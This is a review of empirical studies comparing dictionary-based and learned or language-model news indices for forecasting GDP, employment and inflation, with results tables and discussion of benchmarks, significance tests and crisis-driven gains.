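Several studies of output and employment have compared fixed dictionaries with learned measures on the same articles. The learned measures usually forecast better, most clearly in a British study and a Swiss one. Most of their advantage comes from one or two crises, so the headline figures overstate how reliable it is. In a test on US data, a fixed dictionary also improved forecasts that already used published economic indicators.

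### Word counts from three British newspapers

Turrell and colleagues collected 528,157 articles on the economy, companies and markets that the *Guardian*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Daily Mail* published between 1990 and January 2019. They turned the articles into monthly series using 14 simple methods, none fitted to an economic variable. The methods include counts of the word stems "econom" and "uncertain", keyword rules such as the EPU rule, and several sentiment dictionaries, including one that Ricardo Correa and colleagues compiled for central banks' financial stability reports. The nine forecast targets include GDP, unemployment, industrial production, household consumption and consumer prices.

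Many of these series improved the forecasts of an autoregression with one lag, especially for GDP and its components. The autoregression's RMSE for unemployment six months ahead was 0.43. Adding a log-scaled count of "econom", adjusted for how many of the day's articles contained the word, lowered it by 16%, to 0.36. The financial stability dictionary did best overall, although it was not written for popular newspapers. The uncertainty measures, including the EPU rule, did worst.

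Most of these gains disappeared once the benchmark also included the two economic factors. Turrell and colleagues note in their 2019 draft that the finance-related dictionaries kept more of their predictive value than the plain word counts, perhaps because the factors mostly describe the real economy. The simple measures may still hold some information, which a Clark-West test might have detected.

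For the machine-learning models, the researchers replaced the single series with the average monthly count of each of 9,660 terms. The terms came from the sentiment dictionaries and a dictionary of economics, so people chose the vocabulary and the models only set the weights. This kind of tuning yields a forecast but no lasting index, because the weights change every month.

The researchers tried six methods. A neural network passes weighted sums of its inputs through layers of simple nonlinear functions. Ridge regression and the lasso are linear methods, and the elastic net combines their two penalties. A random forest averages many decision trees, and a support vector machine fits a curve while ignoring small errors. The neural network's forecasts of GDP three months ahead from the *Daily Mail* had an RMSE of 0.80, 33% lower than the autoregression's 1.19.

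Nine targets, three horizons and three newspapers give 81 comparisons for each method. The table counts those in which the model with text had a significantly lower error (Diebold-Mariano test, 10% level). All the models, including the benchmarks, used the target's latest value and the two factors.

| Method with text | Against the same method without text | Against linear regression without text |
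|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 65 | 37 |
| Ridge regression | 60 | 29 |
| Support vector machine | 66 | 12 |
| Random forest | 1 | 5 |
| Elastic net | 7 | 1 |
| Lasso | 1 | 1 |

Chance alone would produce about four successes in a column, because the test is two-sided. The neural network and ridge regression have far more than that in both columns. But the 81 comparisons are not independent, since results from three newspapers covering the same economy will tend to succeed or fail together.

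The middle column is the closest to holding β at zero, but its benchmark may be too weak. The support vector machine with text beat the version without text in 66 cases but beat linear regression in only 12, so the version without text must often have forecast badly. Turrell and colleagues expected this, since such methods suit large numbers of inputs and may do no better than linear regression with only a few. They also fixed the methods' settings in advance, and those settings may suit the models with text better. A fair estimate of what the text added probably lies between the two columns.

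The lasso and the elastic net, which both try to find a short list of useful words, failed. According to the draft, the lasso appeared to put no weight on the word counts. The methods that succeeded mostly spread small weights over many words. This is evidence against searching for a handful of keywords, at least with 36 months of data, although a milder penalty might have let the lasso keep some words.

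The draft cites Giacomini and White's theory for rolling windows to justify using the Diebold-Mariano test on nested models. This is reasonable with a 36-month window, although Zhu and Timmermann's objections still apply.

### A Swiss index learned from invented articles

The Swiss index never uses GDP data in its construction, so it separates learning from tuning. Beck, Eckert and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring economic outlook in the news*, started with about 27 million German and French articles from 159 Swiss media outlets, published since January 1999. They built the index, called NEOS, in five steps:

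1. A language model computes an embedding of 1,024 numbers for each article.
2. A classifier, trained on articles whose newspaper section is known, picks out about 3.1 million articles on the economy.
3. A large language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes 256 imitation news articles, half with a clearly positive economic outlook and half with a clearly negative one.
4. A logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, learns to tell the two halves apart from their embeddings.
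5. The regression gives each real article a probability of being positive, and the monthly average of these probabilities is the index.

For comparison, the researchers computed two dictionary indices from the same news. One is an EPU index with German and French keywords. The other applies a German translation of an English sentiment lexicon of more than 6,000 words to the German articles that enter NEOS.

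The benchmark forecasts year-on-year GDP growth from its latest published value, which is one quarter old. Each rival model adds one index to the benchmark. The first estimation uses eight quarters of data, and the window then expands. Through early 2025, this gives fewer than 100 forecasts at each horizon. The table gives each model's mean absolute error divided by the benchmark's. The p-values in parentheses come from a modified Diebold-Mariano test, whose standard errors allow for errors that are correlated and have unequal variance.

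| Index added to the autoregression | Current quarter | Next quarter | Two quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEOS | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.78 (0.06) | 0.80 (0.05) |
| NEOS with the third month's first 7 days | 0.87 (0.03) | 0.79 (0.06) | 0.80 (0.05) |
| NEOS with 14 days | 0.87 (0.03) | 0.78 (0.06) | 0.79 (0.04) |
| NEOS with 21 days | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.78 (0.06) | 0.77 (0.03) |
| EPU index | 1.12 (0.09) | 1.11 (0.89) | 1.01 (0.52) |
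| Sentiment lexicon | 1.00 (0.49) | 0.97 (0.41) | 0.93 (0.30) |
| Business situation survey (KOF) | 1.06 (0.86) | 1.01 (0.67) | 1.00 (0.48) |
| Consumer sentiment survey (SECO) | 1.09 (0.80) | 1.01 (0.53) | 0.99 (0.47) |
| Purchasing managers' index, manufacturing | 0.94 (0.22) | 0.85 (0.16) | 0.84 (0.09) |
| Purchasing managers' index, services | 0.89 (0.10) | 0.95 (0.10) | 0.92 (0.12) |

NEOS lowered the error by 12% to 23%, but neither dictionary index gave a significant gain. The ratios in the EPU row match those in the appendix for a sample that starts in 2009, so the row probably covers only that shorter period, as the KOF row does. For the current quarter, the EPU p-value is 0.86 in the appendix but 0.09 in the main table. The larger figure is consistent with the EPU model forecasting worse than its benchmark. The services index starts only in 2014.

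The comparison put the dictionaries at some disadvantage. The EPU index measures uncertainty, not whether the outlook is good. The lexicon lost some meaning in translation, and the researchers used it for plain word counts, which miss negations such as "not happy". A lexicon written in German by people who know the Swiss press might have done better.

Beck and colleagues also tested each index against the autoregression but did not test NEOS directly against the lexicon. A significant gain for one and an insignificant gain for the other do not prove that the two differ. Their closest test to a direct comparison is a full-sample regression that includes NEOS, both dictionary indices, a manufacturing survey and a consumer survey. NEOS had a positive and significant coefficient one and two quarters ahead, whether or not the sample included the pandemic, but in the current quarter it was significant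 only without the pandemic, at the 10% level. This regression is an in-sample version of the Both model, so it shows that NEOS holds information the dictionaries lack but does not measure how much the forecasts would improve.

Results for shorter samples reveal which of the findings are stable:

| Sample | Index | Current quarter | Next quarter | Two quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2025 | NEOS | 0.94 (0.18) | 1.00 (0.51) | 0.93 (0.10) |
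| 2009–2025 | Sentiment lexicon | 1.20 (0.95) | 1.11 (0.74) | 1.05 (0.68) |
| 2014–2025 | NEOS | 0.94 (0.20) | 0.91 (0.09) | 0.89 (0.04) |
| 2014–2025 | Sentiment lexicon | 1.29 (0.97) | 1.06 (0.60) | 1.05 (0.62) |

The gain over the autoregression shrinks to between 0% and 11%, and only one of the six p-values is below 0.05. The researchers say their findings carry over to these samples. That is fair for the ranking, because NEOS had a lower error than the lexicon at every horizon in all three samples, but generous for the size of the gain.

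The models are nested and the window expands, so Giacomini and White's theory does not cover the test. If the Diebold-Mariano test is as conservative with absolute errors as it was in the simulations with squared errors, the p-values understate the evidence for NEOS, and the lexicon's p-values are little help in judging whether it contains information. The Clark-West correction would not resolve this, because it was derived for squared errors.

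The autoregressive benchmark is also easy to beat. Turrell and colleagues' dictionaries beat an autoregression too, but lost most of their advantage when economic factors were added to it. The Swiss forecasts include no such factors, although NEOS did better than every survey in the table. The closest was the services index, which came within a point of it in the current quarter.

### A dictionary against published indicators

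The strongest result for a fixed dictionary comes from the United States. In *Forecasting with Economic News*, Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan (2022) scored 6.6 million articles published in six newspapers from 1980 to 2019. Their dictionary gives each word a value between −1 and 1. Unlike a plain word count, their method scores only words that are grammatically linked to a chosen term. In the phrase "the economy is becoming more vulnerable", for example, "vulnerable" counts towards sentiment about the economy and "more" strengthens its score. They built six indices this way, covering the economy, the financial sector, inflation, manufacturing, monetary policy and unemployment.

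The forecasts cover 2002 to 2019 and use the economic data as published at each date. The benchmark contains the target's own past values and three published indices, which condense many economic and financial series. Two of these indices did not exist in 2002, so the benchmark is stronger than the one a forecaster would have had then. The table shows p-values from Rogier Quaedvlieg's test, which compares squared errors over all horizons together. A low value indicates that adding the text improved the forecasts.

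| Forecast with text | GDP growth | Industrial production | Payroll employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy index | 0.646 | 0.831 | 0.008 |
| Financial sector index | 0.923 | 0.980 | 0.180 |
| Inflation index | 0.988 | 0.972 | 0.921 |
| Manufacturing index | 0.990 | 0.035 | 0.177 |
| Monetary policy index | 0.950 | 0.076 | 0.149 |
| Unemployment index | 0.920 | 0.098 | 0.983 |
| Average of the six forecasts | 0.143 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
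| Lasso choosing among all inputs | 0.675 | 0.987 | 0.051 |

Four of the 18 single-index results have p-values below 0.10, compared with about two expected by chance. The average of the six forecasts is better evidence because it doesn't require choosing an index, and it clearly improved forecasts of industrial production and employment. Nothing significantly improved forecasts of GDP. Averaging also beat the lasso, which chose its inputs from the data, for all three targets by this measure.

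Barbaglia and colleagues did not test a learned index on these articles in their main comparison, so their results do not show whether dictionaries or learned indices forecast better. They do show that a dictionary can improve on a benchmark with economic indicators, which Turrell and colleagues' simple measures mostly failed to do. The difference may come from the grammar rules, the separate index for each subject or the longer estimation sample. Quaedvlieg's test uses raw squared errors without a Clark-West correction, so it may understate the gains.

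Evidence from Europe is similar but less detailed. Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan (2024), in *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data*, measured news sentiment for the five major European economies using more than 27 million articles from 26 newspapers in five languages. They found that the sentiment indicators remained significant predictors after controlling for other available data. Saiz and Medina Magro, in *What can newspaper articles reveal about the euro area economy?*, built dictionary indices for Germany, France, Italy and Spain from articles in their original languages. They report that the combined index was a reliable indicator for the euro area in several nowcasting and forecasting experiments. That result is a reason to suspect that translation hurt the Swiss lexicon's performance.

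In *Nowcasting Euro area GDP with news sentiment*, Ashwin, Kalamara and Saiz used articles from 15 European newspapers, machine-translated into English. General-purpose sentiment dictionaries sometimes produced better nowcasts than dictionaries with an economic focus. The news helped most early in the quarter, before other indicators were available.

### Learned topics and tuned combinations

Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud (2020), in *News media vs. FRED-MD for macroeconomic forecasting*, used a topic model, a method that falls between a dictionary and a tuned index. They ran it on 22.5 million articles from the Dow Jones news service and obtained 80 topics, such as health care, personal finance and the bond market. For each topic, a monthly series measures how much of the news concerns it. They estimated the topics on articles from 1985 to 1995 only and forecast from 1996 to early 2020.

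The forecasting models learned how to weight the news topics. The study compared their forecasts of US GDP, consumption and investment, for the current quarter and the next two, with forecasts from FRED-MD, a data set of more than 100 monthly economic indicators. For consumption, the news forecasts were more accurate in seven of nine cases. For investment, the indicator forecasts were more accurate in every case, and for GDP there was no significant difference.

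The RMSE relative to an autoregression shows the same division:

| Target | Relative RMSE, best news model | Significant cases out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 0.86–0.94 | 9 |
| Investment | 0.88–1.05 | 0 |
| GDP | 0.93–1.00 | 0 |

The figures for the best news model somewhat overstate how well news predicts, because the researchers chose the model after seeing the results. To check this, they combined forecasts using weights estimated only from earlier errors. In the first month of a quarter, the news models together received more than 70% of the weight for consumption and more than 50% for GDP during most of the period.

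The Diebold-Mariano test suits most of these comparisons because neither the autoregression nor the models with economic indicators are special cases of the news models, which leave out the target's own past values. The exception is a comparison with a constant growth rate, which a news model reproduces if it gives every topic zero weight.

The researchers also tried adding a dictionary-based measure of tone. For each topic and day, they found the most representative article, scored its tone with the Harvard IV word list, and multiplied the topic's share by the score. This worsened forecasts of consumption and hardly changed those of GDP and investment. Using the tone alone did not help either. The learned topics thus beat the dictionary on the same articles for consumption and roughly matched it for GDP and investment, although the tone measure was crude and one article per topic per day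 is a small sample of the coverage.

David Ardia, Keven Bluteau and Kris Boudt's *Questioning the news about economic growth* (2019) combines the two approaches by tuning the weights on dictionary scores while keeping the dictionaries fixed. As Turrell and colleagues describe it, the study sorted articles by topic using expert judgement and a data provider's tags, then scored each topic's articles with several dictionaries. An elastic net selected from the many resulting sentiment series and combined them into one forecast. This forecast beat models without text at horizons longer than nine months. Ellingsen and colleagues, who cite the study's results for US industrial production, also found that news did relatively better at longer horizons.

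Studies of dictionaries disagree partly because some use a single sentiment series while others, such as Ardia, Bluteau and Boudt's, score many series by subject. A single series has to serve every forecast target, and Turrell and colleagues found that it usually adds little to economic factors. With many series, the forecaster can select or average them for each target, and both US studies that used dictionaries this way reported gains.

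### Why the gains come in crises

Turrell and colleagues plotted the difference in squared error between the autoregression and their text models over time. Most of the improvement came from the financial crisis, as did most of the improvement from the best simple measures. Beck and colleagues plotted the running total of differences in absolute error, which fell most steeply in the financial crisis and the pandemic and stayed flat for long stretches in between. In a 2026 summary, they write that the gains in crises "dominate the overall performance advantage" and that in calm periods the index does about as well as the autoregression. Barbaglia and colleagues called the advantage of news "episodic" after a separate check of how accuracy changed over time.

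Part of the explanation is that an autoregression makes larger errors in downturns, which leaves a text model more to improve. If growth stays near 2% and the autoregression forecasts 2%, its errors are small. When output falls by several per cent in a year, the autoregression still uses the last published figure and misses the fall. A text model that predicts a third of the fall then reduces the error more in a single quarter than it could in several calm years, especially if the errors are squared.

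News is also available sooner. In April 2025, the daily version of NEOS fell within days of the US tariff announcement, weeks before any survey or GDP figure could reflect the shock. In the Swiss table, however, adding the first 7, 14 or 21 days of a quarter's third month barely changed the average errors, because most quarters contain no such shock and two months of news already describe them.

A third reason is that the press covers bad news more heavily. In 2008 the amount of text about the financial sector rose sharply and its tone was mostly negative, which pushed Barbaglia and colleagues' financial index to extreme lows. They found more direct evidence by estimating different parts of the distribution of GDP growth. Over the full sample, the economy and financial indices significantly predicted average growth, but no index significantly predicted median growth. They suggest that the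 extreme quarters of 2008–09 drive the average.

Turrell and colleagues also suggest that news may affect the economy more in a crisis, because worried households and firms respond more strongly to what they read. The forecast results can't be used to separate this effect from news that only reports a downturn early, but the distinction doesn't matter for forecast accuracy.

In an exception to the pattern, Ellingsen and colleagues found that their news forecasts of consumption were already more accurate than forecasts from economic indicators before the financial crisis. Participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running US survey, had lower errors than the news models for every target, though almost all of their lead for current-quarter consumption came from the crisis. During the crisis, the news models were more accurate than the statistical models but less accurate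 than the professionals, who could read the news and revise their forecasts.

### How many observations a crisis provides

Gains that come in bursts leave little evidence, whatever the number of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster has 100 quarterly forecasts made two quarters ahead. The text model lowers the squared error by 2.0 in each of ten crisis quarters, which form two runs of five, and changes nothing in the other 90. The average gain is 0.20, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.60, so with the ordinary standard error

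t = 0.20 / (0.60 / √100) ≈ 3.3

This result is weaker than it looks, because quarters within the same crisis are not separate pieces of evidence. The usual formula for a two-quarter horizon allows for correlation only between neighbouring quarters and gives t ≈ 2.1. Allowing for correlation over the full five quarters gives t ≈ 1.6, just short of the one-sided 5% level. That test still relies on a normal approximation, which is doubtful with two events.

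Real samples also contain few deep recessions. The British articles end in January 2019, so that study covers only one, as does the US test for 2002 to 2019. The Swiss sample has two, counting the pandemic. All of these studies include the financial crisis, so their agreement partly comes from measuring the same event repeatedly. Results can depend heavily on that crisis. In the Swiss study, the ratio for the next quarter rises from 0.78 for the full sample to 1.00 when the sample starts in 2009.

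Re-estimation offers some protection against hindsight. In the Swiss model's forecasts of the 2008 downturn, the coefficient on the index was estimated from less than a decade of earlier data, so it could not have been fitted to the crisis. Re-estimation protects less against hindsight in the choice of method, because researchers who compare dictionaries and models today know which years a successful method has to get right. Turrell and colleagues list this kind of hindsight among the ways that future information can leak into a dictionary.

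The 36-month window creates a different problem for the British models. By 2013 it no longer contained any month of the financial crisis, so a neural network had to learn the link between news and output from calm years alone. A fixed dictionary still lists the words that matter in a downturn, but a regression with the same window has no crisis data for estimating how much weight to give them. A longer window would keep those data, but using it assumes that news coverage of the next crisis will resemble coverage of the last one.

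## Dictionaries and learned indices in forecasts of inflation

Learned indices have reduced inflation forecast errors in several studies, but few of these studies also scored a dictionary on the same text. The clearest comparison uses statements by the European Central Bank (ECB). In the sample up to 2019, a learned index beat two dictionary scores at every horizon, but it lost its lead at short horizons once the sample included the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023. Some larger gains in other studies are due in large part to weak benchmarks.

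### Word embeddings from ECB statements

The ECB's President opens each monetary policy press conference by reading out a carefully worded statement on the interest-rate decision, the economy and inflation. Araujo, Bokan and colleagues (2025), in *Word2Prices*, used the statements from 2002 to mid-2023 to forecast euro area core inflation, which leaves out energy and food prices. Each quarter they repeated the following steps, using only the statements available by then:

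1. **Train the embeddings.** Word2Vec, a small neural network, learns to predict each word from up to five words on either side. Each word's embedding has 100 numbers. "Wages", "bottlenecks" and "production" end up close together because the ECB uses them in similar contexts.
2. **Average them.** The average over all the words in a statement, and then over the quarter's statements, gives 100 numbers per quarter.
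3. **Condense them.** Four principal components, the weighted sums that capture most of the movement in the 100 series, replace the full set.
4. **Forecast.** A vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from recent values of all of them, combines the four components with inflation.

This index is closer to a sentiment dictionary than it looks. Averaging word embeddings amounts to multiplying each word's embedding by the word's share of the text and adding up. Each component is then a weighted sum of those averages, so apart from a constant it equals

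m(t) = u(1)·s(1,t) + u(2)·s(2,t) + …

where s(w,t) is the share of word w in quarter t's statements and u(w) is a score for that word. A sentiment dictionary has the same form, except that people choose the scores and most words score zero. Word2Vec derives a score for every word from the way the ECB uses it. The index is learned but not tuned, because inflation data play no part in the scores. Like a plain word count, it ignores word order. "Inflation will rise but growth will not" and "growth will rise but inflation will not" would get the same value.

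The benchmark is an autoregression for inflation, the same model without the text, so the two are nested. The first forecasts use data up to the end of 2007, which leaves only 20 usable quarters to estimate the 21 coefficients in the inflation equation (four lags of five variables and a constant). Least squares could not estimate the equation, so the researchers used Bayesian priors that pull the coefficients towards zero.

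They ran the same exercise with six other measures of the same statements. Two are dictionary scores, one for sentiment about inflation and one for the sentiment of the Governing Council, which sets ECB policy. Two are placebos that should not improve the forecasts: the number of times a statement contains "inflation" and the statement's length. The last two use embeddings from ready-made language models, BERT and a model from OpenAI. The table gives each model's MSPE relative to the autoregression for 2008 to 2023 and for 2008 to 2019.

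| Text measure | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.73 | 0.83 / 0.70 |
| BERT | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.88 | 0.68 / 0.89 | 0.64 / 0.91 |
| OpenAI | 0.77 / 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.74 / 0.76 |
| Dictionary, inflation | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 0.89 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Dictionary, Governing Council | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.94 |
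| Count of "inflation" | 1.03 / 1.03 | 1.08 / 1.06 | 1.10 / 1.09 | 1.11 / 1.13 |
| Statement length | 1.02 / 1.02 | 1.02 / 1.06 | 1.00 / 1.08 | 1.00 / 1.10 |

These are ratios of squared errors, so Word2Vec's 0.83 at four quarters means its RMSE was about 9% lower than the benchmark's. Up to 2019, the reduction was about 17%.

Araujo and colleagues conclude that embeddings extract more from the statements than sentiment scores do. The results for 2008 to 2019 support this at all four horizons. Over the full sample, Word2Vec did clearly better at three and four quarters, but the inflation dictionary had a slightly lower error at one and two. The Word2Vec model also used four text series, while each dictionary model used one. The study has no significance test, and with about 60 overlapping forecasts, a gap as small as 0.94 against 0.97 could easily be due to chance.

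Counting the word "inflation" made the forecasts worse, although the share of *Wall Street Journal* headlines containing "inflat" followed US inflation closely in Marcellino and Stevanovic's data. This is probably because a central bank with an inflation target discusses inflation in every statement, whereas a newspaper puts it in headlines mainly when prices are in the news.

### Controlling for the ECB's own projections

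Staff at the ECB and the national central banks prepare inflation projections every quarter, and the statements draw on them, so the embeddings might only recover the staff's numbers from the text. Araujo and colleagues checked this with an encompassing regression that combines the text forecast, with weight λ, and a forecast based on the projections. The table gives their estimates of λ, with standard errors in parentheses.

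| Sample | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2019 | 0.37 (0.22) | 0.55 (0.21) | 0.56 (0.23) | 0.52 (0.21) |
| Full sample | 0.22 (0.24) | 0.04 (0.26) | 0.26 (0.32) | 0.68 (0.31) |

In data up to 2019, the estimated weight on the text was about half at horizons of two quarters or more. The researchers suggest that the text captures the Governing Council's view of the risks, or its disagreements with the staff. Over the full sample, only the weight at four quarters is more than two standard errors above zero.

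The rival forecast came from another vector autoregression, which contained core inflation and the staff projections for the next four quarters, rather than directly from those projections. Estimating that model on a short sample may have made its forecasts worse than the staff's own, which would push λ up. Using the published projections directly would have been simpler and might have given a rival forecast that was harder to beat.

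Araujo and colleagues also note that their index is hard to interpret. Oh, Shintani and Goshima (2026) work on that problem with US data. They adapt a large language model to the Federal Reserve's vocabulary and use it to forecast consumer price inflation, aiming to trace each forecast to particular elements of the Fed's communication.

### A language-model index from the *Wall Street Journal*

Kwon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Parsing the Pulse*, built an inflation index from about 200,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles published between 2000 and April 2025. The language model GPT-4.1 mini selected about 28,000 articles that bear on inflation, based on their headlines and opening sentences. GPT-5 mini then classified the full text of each by whether it pointed to rising or falling inflationary pressure. The index summarises these classifications and uses no price data.

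The researchers added the index to two simple models of twelve-month inflation. The first, an autoregression with one lag, forecasts next month and feeds each forecast back in to reach later months. The second, a local projection, uses a separate regression for each horizon to predict inflation h months ahead directly from today's figure. The first estimation uses half the sample, so the forecasts begin around 2012. The table shows the RMSE without the index and then with it.

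| Months ahead | CPI, iterated | CPI, direct | Core CPI, iterated | Core CPI, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 → 0.33 | 0.39 → 0.33 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 0.36 → 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.58 → 0.52 | 0.65 → 0.55 | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.58 → 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.85 → 0.75 | 0.97 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.66 | 0.85 → 0.74 |
| 12 | 1.27 → 1.30 | 1.35 → 1.35 | 1.42 → 1.21 | 1.43 → 1.33 |
| 24 | 1.51 → 1.98 | 1.37 → 1.38 | 2.47 → 2.15 | 1.66 → 1.59 |

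The index lowered the error in every case up to six months ahead, by 4% to 17%. It did not help forecasts of headline inflation at 12 and 24 months, and it raised the iterated model's error by 31% at 24 months. The iterated equations include no forecast of the index, so they appear to hold it at its latest value for two years. The direct regression can avoid this because it estimates a separate coefficient for each horizon, which can be close to zero when the index no longer helps.

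For core inflation two years ahead, the index cut the iterated model's error by 13%, to 2.15, but this was still well above the 1.66 of the direct regression without text. In the same study's growth forecasts, news helped the iterated model even more, cutting its error for the Chicago Fed's activity index two years ahead by 78%, from 5.15 to 1.11. The direct regression without news still had a lower error, 0.84.

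Kwon and colleagues report no significance tests and no dictionary score for the same articles, so their results don't show whether a word list would have done as well. The scores may also contain hindsight. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found this problem in ChatGPT's own inflation forecasts, which matched standard benchmarks on past data but were largely inaccurate and stale in real time.

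### News topics and Reddit discussions

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Inflation Using Economic Narratives*, split more than 880,000 articles from the same newspaper into topics, turned each topic into a time series and used machine learning to weight the series to predict inflation. Their forecasts were more accurate than the benchmarks, especially in recessions and at long horizons, and the topics still added information after the researchers controlled for a large set of macroeconomic data. Much of the predictive power came from coverage of inflation expectations and of the prices of particular goods. Ardia and Bluteau, who tune keywords to inflation using *Journal* articles, use inflation data to build the index itself, whereas Hong, Jiang and colleagues use it only to weight the topics.

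The control for macroeconomic data matters because Turrell and colleagues' simple text measures lost most of their advantage when compared with a benchmark that included such data. The long-horizon result conflicts with that of Kwon and colleagues, whose single index stopped improving headline forecasts at horizons beyond six months. A set of topics may stay useful at longer horizons because the algorithm can choose different topics for each one, but the two studies also use different benchmarks and test periods.

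Social media text is written by consumers instead of journalists. *Reddit's 'pulse' on US inflation* (Del Monaco, Longo and colleagues, 2026) uses posts and comments about inflation from economics forums on Reddit. Human annotators and ChatGPT labelled a sample, and the researchers fine-tuned several language models on it, meaning they trained existing models further on the labelled examples. The models then scored the discussions to produce monthly indicators, which are learned from the labels but not tuned for forecasting.

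The Reddit indicators improved forecasts of headline CPI and core PCE inflation (the Federal Reserve's preferred measure) at horizons up to 18 months. The benchmarks included autoregressions that added households' expectations from the University of Michigan survey and inflation swaps, contracts whose prices reflect the inflation investors expect. Both already contain opinions about future prices, so this is a more demanding comparison than a plain autoregression. For the current month, the indicators were competitive with the Cleveland Fed's inflation nowcast, though the researchers do not claim that they clearly beat it. Small fine-tuned models often did nearly as well as much larger ones.

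Boss, Longo and Onorante (2025), in *Nowcasting the euro area with social media data*, used a large language model to extract signals about inflation and unemployment from millions of Reddit posts and comments. Their nowcasts were consistently more accurate than those using daily newspaper sentiment or financial variables, and the gain was largest during and after the pandemic. The Reddit and newspaper measures differ in both source and scoring method, so either could explain the gain over newspaper sentiment.

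### Three scores for the same Canadian articles

*Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* compares three ways of scoring more than 50,000 Canadian newspaper articles about monetary policy. The first is a sentiment dictionary of central-bank vocabulary. The second is FinBERT, which labels each sentence positive, negative or neutral. The third is a set of six generative language models, which give each sentence a score between −1 and 1.

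The study does not rank the dictionary, FinBERT and the generative models as predictors of inflation. The researchers left the generative models' scores out of the forecasting exercise because those models had read text from after the forecast dates, and the published forecasts don't compare the dictionary with FinBERT. Many pairs of generative models had scores with correlations above 0.7, while agreement with the dictionary was much lower. The researchers take this as a sign that the dictionary misses part of the meaning. But agreement among language models doesn't show that any of them forecasts better, since they may share the same errors.

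Another part of the study compares how well the dictionary and FinBERT explain the Bank of Canada's interest rate from 1991 to 2019. In ordinary regressions, a one-standard-deviation rise in the dictionary score was associated with a rate 0.24 percentage points higher (standard error 0.06), against 0.09 for FinBERT (standard error 0.11). With instrumental variables, which allow for the press and the central bank influencing each other within the quarter, both scores were significant. The generative models' scores failed the checks that this method requires. The dictionary, the simplest method, therefore did at least as well as FinBERT, but only in explaining past interest rates.

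### What each benchmark demands

Inflation studies use random walks, autoregressions and professional forecasts as benchmarks, and a text model has to do different things to beat each one. The regression with text may include the latest inflation rate as a control.

| Benchmark | Restriction on the text regression | Nested? |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | β = 0, no constant, and a coefficient of 1 on the latest rate | Yes |
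| Autoregression | β = 0 | Yes |
| Professional forecast as a rival | None | No |
| Professional forecast as a control in both models | β = 0 | Yes |

The Clark-West test suits the second and fourth rows, and the Diebold-Mariano test suits the third. The random walk fixes other parameters as well as β, so, as with GDP growth, part of a text model's gain over it may come from inflation's tendency to return to its average. If the text model leaves out past inflation, the random walk is not a special case of it.

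A random walk is also harder to beat on some measures of inflation than on others. Consecutive figures for twelve-month inflation share eleven monthly price changes, so this month's figure is a good forecast of next month's. Inflation over a single quarter is more erratic and often has a seasonal pattern, which a random walk gets wrong because it repeats one quarter's seasonal effect in the next.

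The Canadian forecasts may show this effect. They predict quarterly CPI changes, and their gain over the random walk varies widely with the horizon. The first row of the table gives the relative RMSE for all the text models combined. The second row gives it for a forecast that always predicts average inflation in an invented series. In that series, inflation is above average by a for two quarters and below average by a for the next two, plus random noise with variance a².

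| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian text models | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Constant forecast, invented series | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The constant forecast uses no information about the future, but its pattern closely resembles that of the text models. Two and six quarters ahead, the random walk uses prices from one half of the year to forecast the other half, and its errors are largest. Four and eight quarters ahead, it uses prices from the same half of the year. If the Canadian price series is not seasonally adjusted, much of the reported gain could come from this mismatch. The gains are significant at the 1% level at two and six quarters, but that doesn't show whether they come from the news or from the random walk's errors. The researchers list an autoregression as a second benchmark but report relative errors only against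 the random walk.

An autoregression is harder to beat because it estimates how quickly inflation returns to its average, but it can still leave out information that a forecaster has. The models in *Parsing the Pulse* predict twelve-month inflation from its latest value alone. Next month's figure will drop the monthly price change from a year earlier, which is already published, but a model with one lag doesn't use that information. Some of the index's gains at short horizons might disappear against a benchmark that used it.

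Professional forecasters read the same newspapers that the text model uses, along with data and company reports, and can use judgement. An index adds to their forecasts only if it captures information they missed or gave too little weight. An up-to-date professional forecast is therefore the most demanding of these benchmarks, but a quarterly survey can be weeks old by the time a daily index registers a shock.

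### The surge of 2021 to 2023

Inflation in these years rose much further than any model estimated on the earlier data would have predicted, and squaring the errors gives the surge a large weight. Suppose an autoregression has an MSPE of 0.04 in 48 calm quarters and 0.64 in 16 turbulent ones. The turbulent quarters make up 25% of the sample but 84% of the total squared error.

The ECB results therefore allow an estimate of how each text measure did after 2019. The full-sample ratio is an average of the ratios for the two periods, weighted by each period's share of the benchmark's squared error. Word2Vec's ratio two quarters ahead is 0.97 for the full sample and 0.77 up to 2019, so its ratio for 2020 to 2023 must be above 0.97. If the later period has the invented weight of 84%, that ratio is about 1.01, no better than the autoregression. The same calculation gives 0.98 for the inflation dictionary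 and 0.75 for BERT.

BERT likely did better in these years because it learned English from a huge collection of general text. Its training ended in 2018, so it had no information about the surge. Word2Vec, trained only on ECB statements, cannot learn what a word implies until the ECB has used it several times, and the statements before 2021 rarely mentioned supply bottlenecks. In calm years, however, BERT was less accurate than Word2Vec at horizons of two quarters or more. The choice between the two methods therefore depends heavily on a single episode, the surge.

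The other studies provide less evidence. *Parsing the Pulse* includes the surge in its test period and does not report results without it, so its six-month gains could come mostly from those three years. Boss and colleagues found their largest gains in unusual times, which agrees with the pattern for output, but the Word2Vec results show the opposite.

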